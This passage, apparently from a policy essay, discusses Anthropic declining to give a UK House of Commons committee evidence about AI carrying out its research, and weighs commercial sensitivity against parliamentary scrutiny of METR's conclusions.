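Anthropic may well have been right to withhold the evidence. If AI is doing much of the company's research, a description of how it does so could be valuable to a competitor and might be hard to rediscover quickly. But Anthropic would also lose money if its competitors caught up, so it has a reason to withhold the evidence even if publication would be better for everyone else. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter to a UK House of Commons committee, saying that the information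 was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White declined to give the committee the missing material, accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

The committee's chair replied the same day, 4 December, arguing that a good reason to keep information out of a publication isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee that would treat it as confidential, and asking for the full report by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). This is much like Hobbhahn and Chan's restricted circulation. Members of Parliament don't train AI models, so competitors would gain little unless somebody leaked the report. The committee could then check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. But to judge whether publishing the report would speed up other developers, the committee would need advice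 from people who know how to train such models, many of whom work for Anthropic or its competitors.
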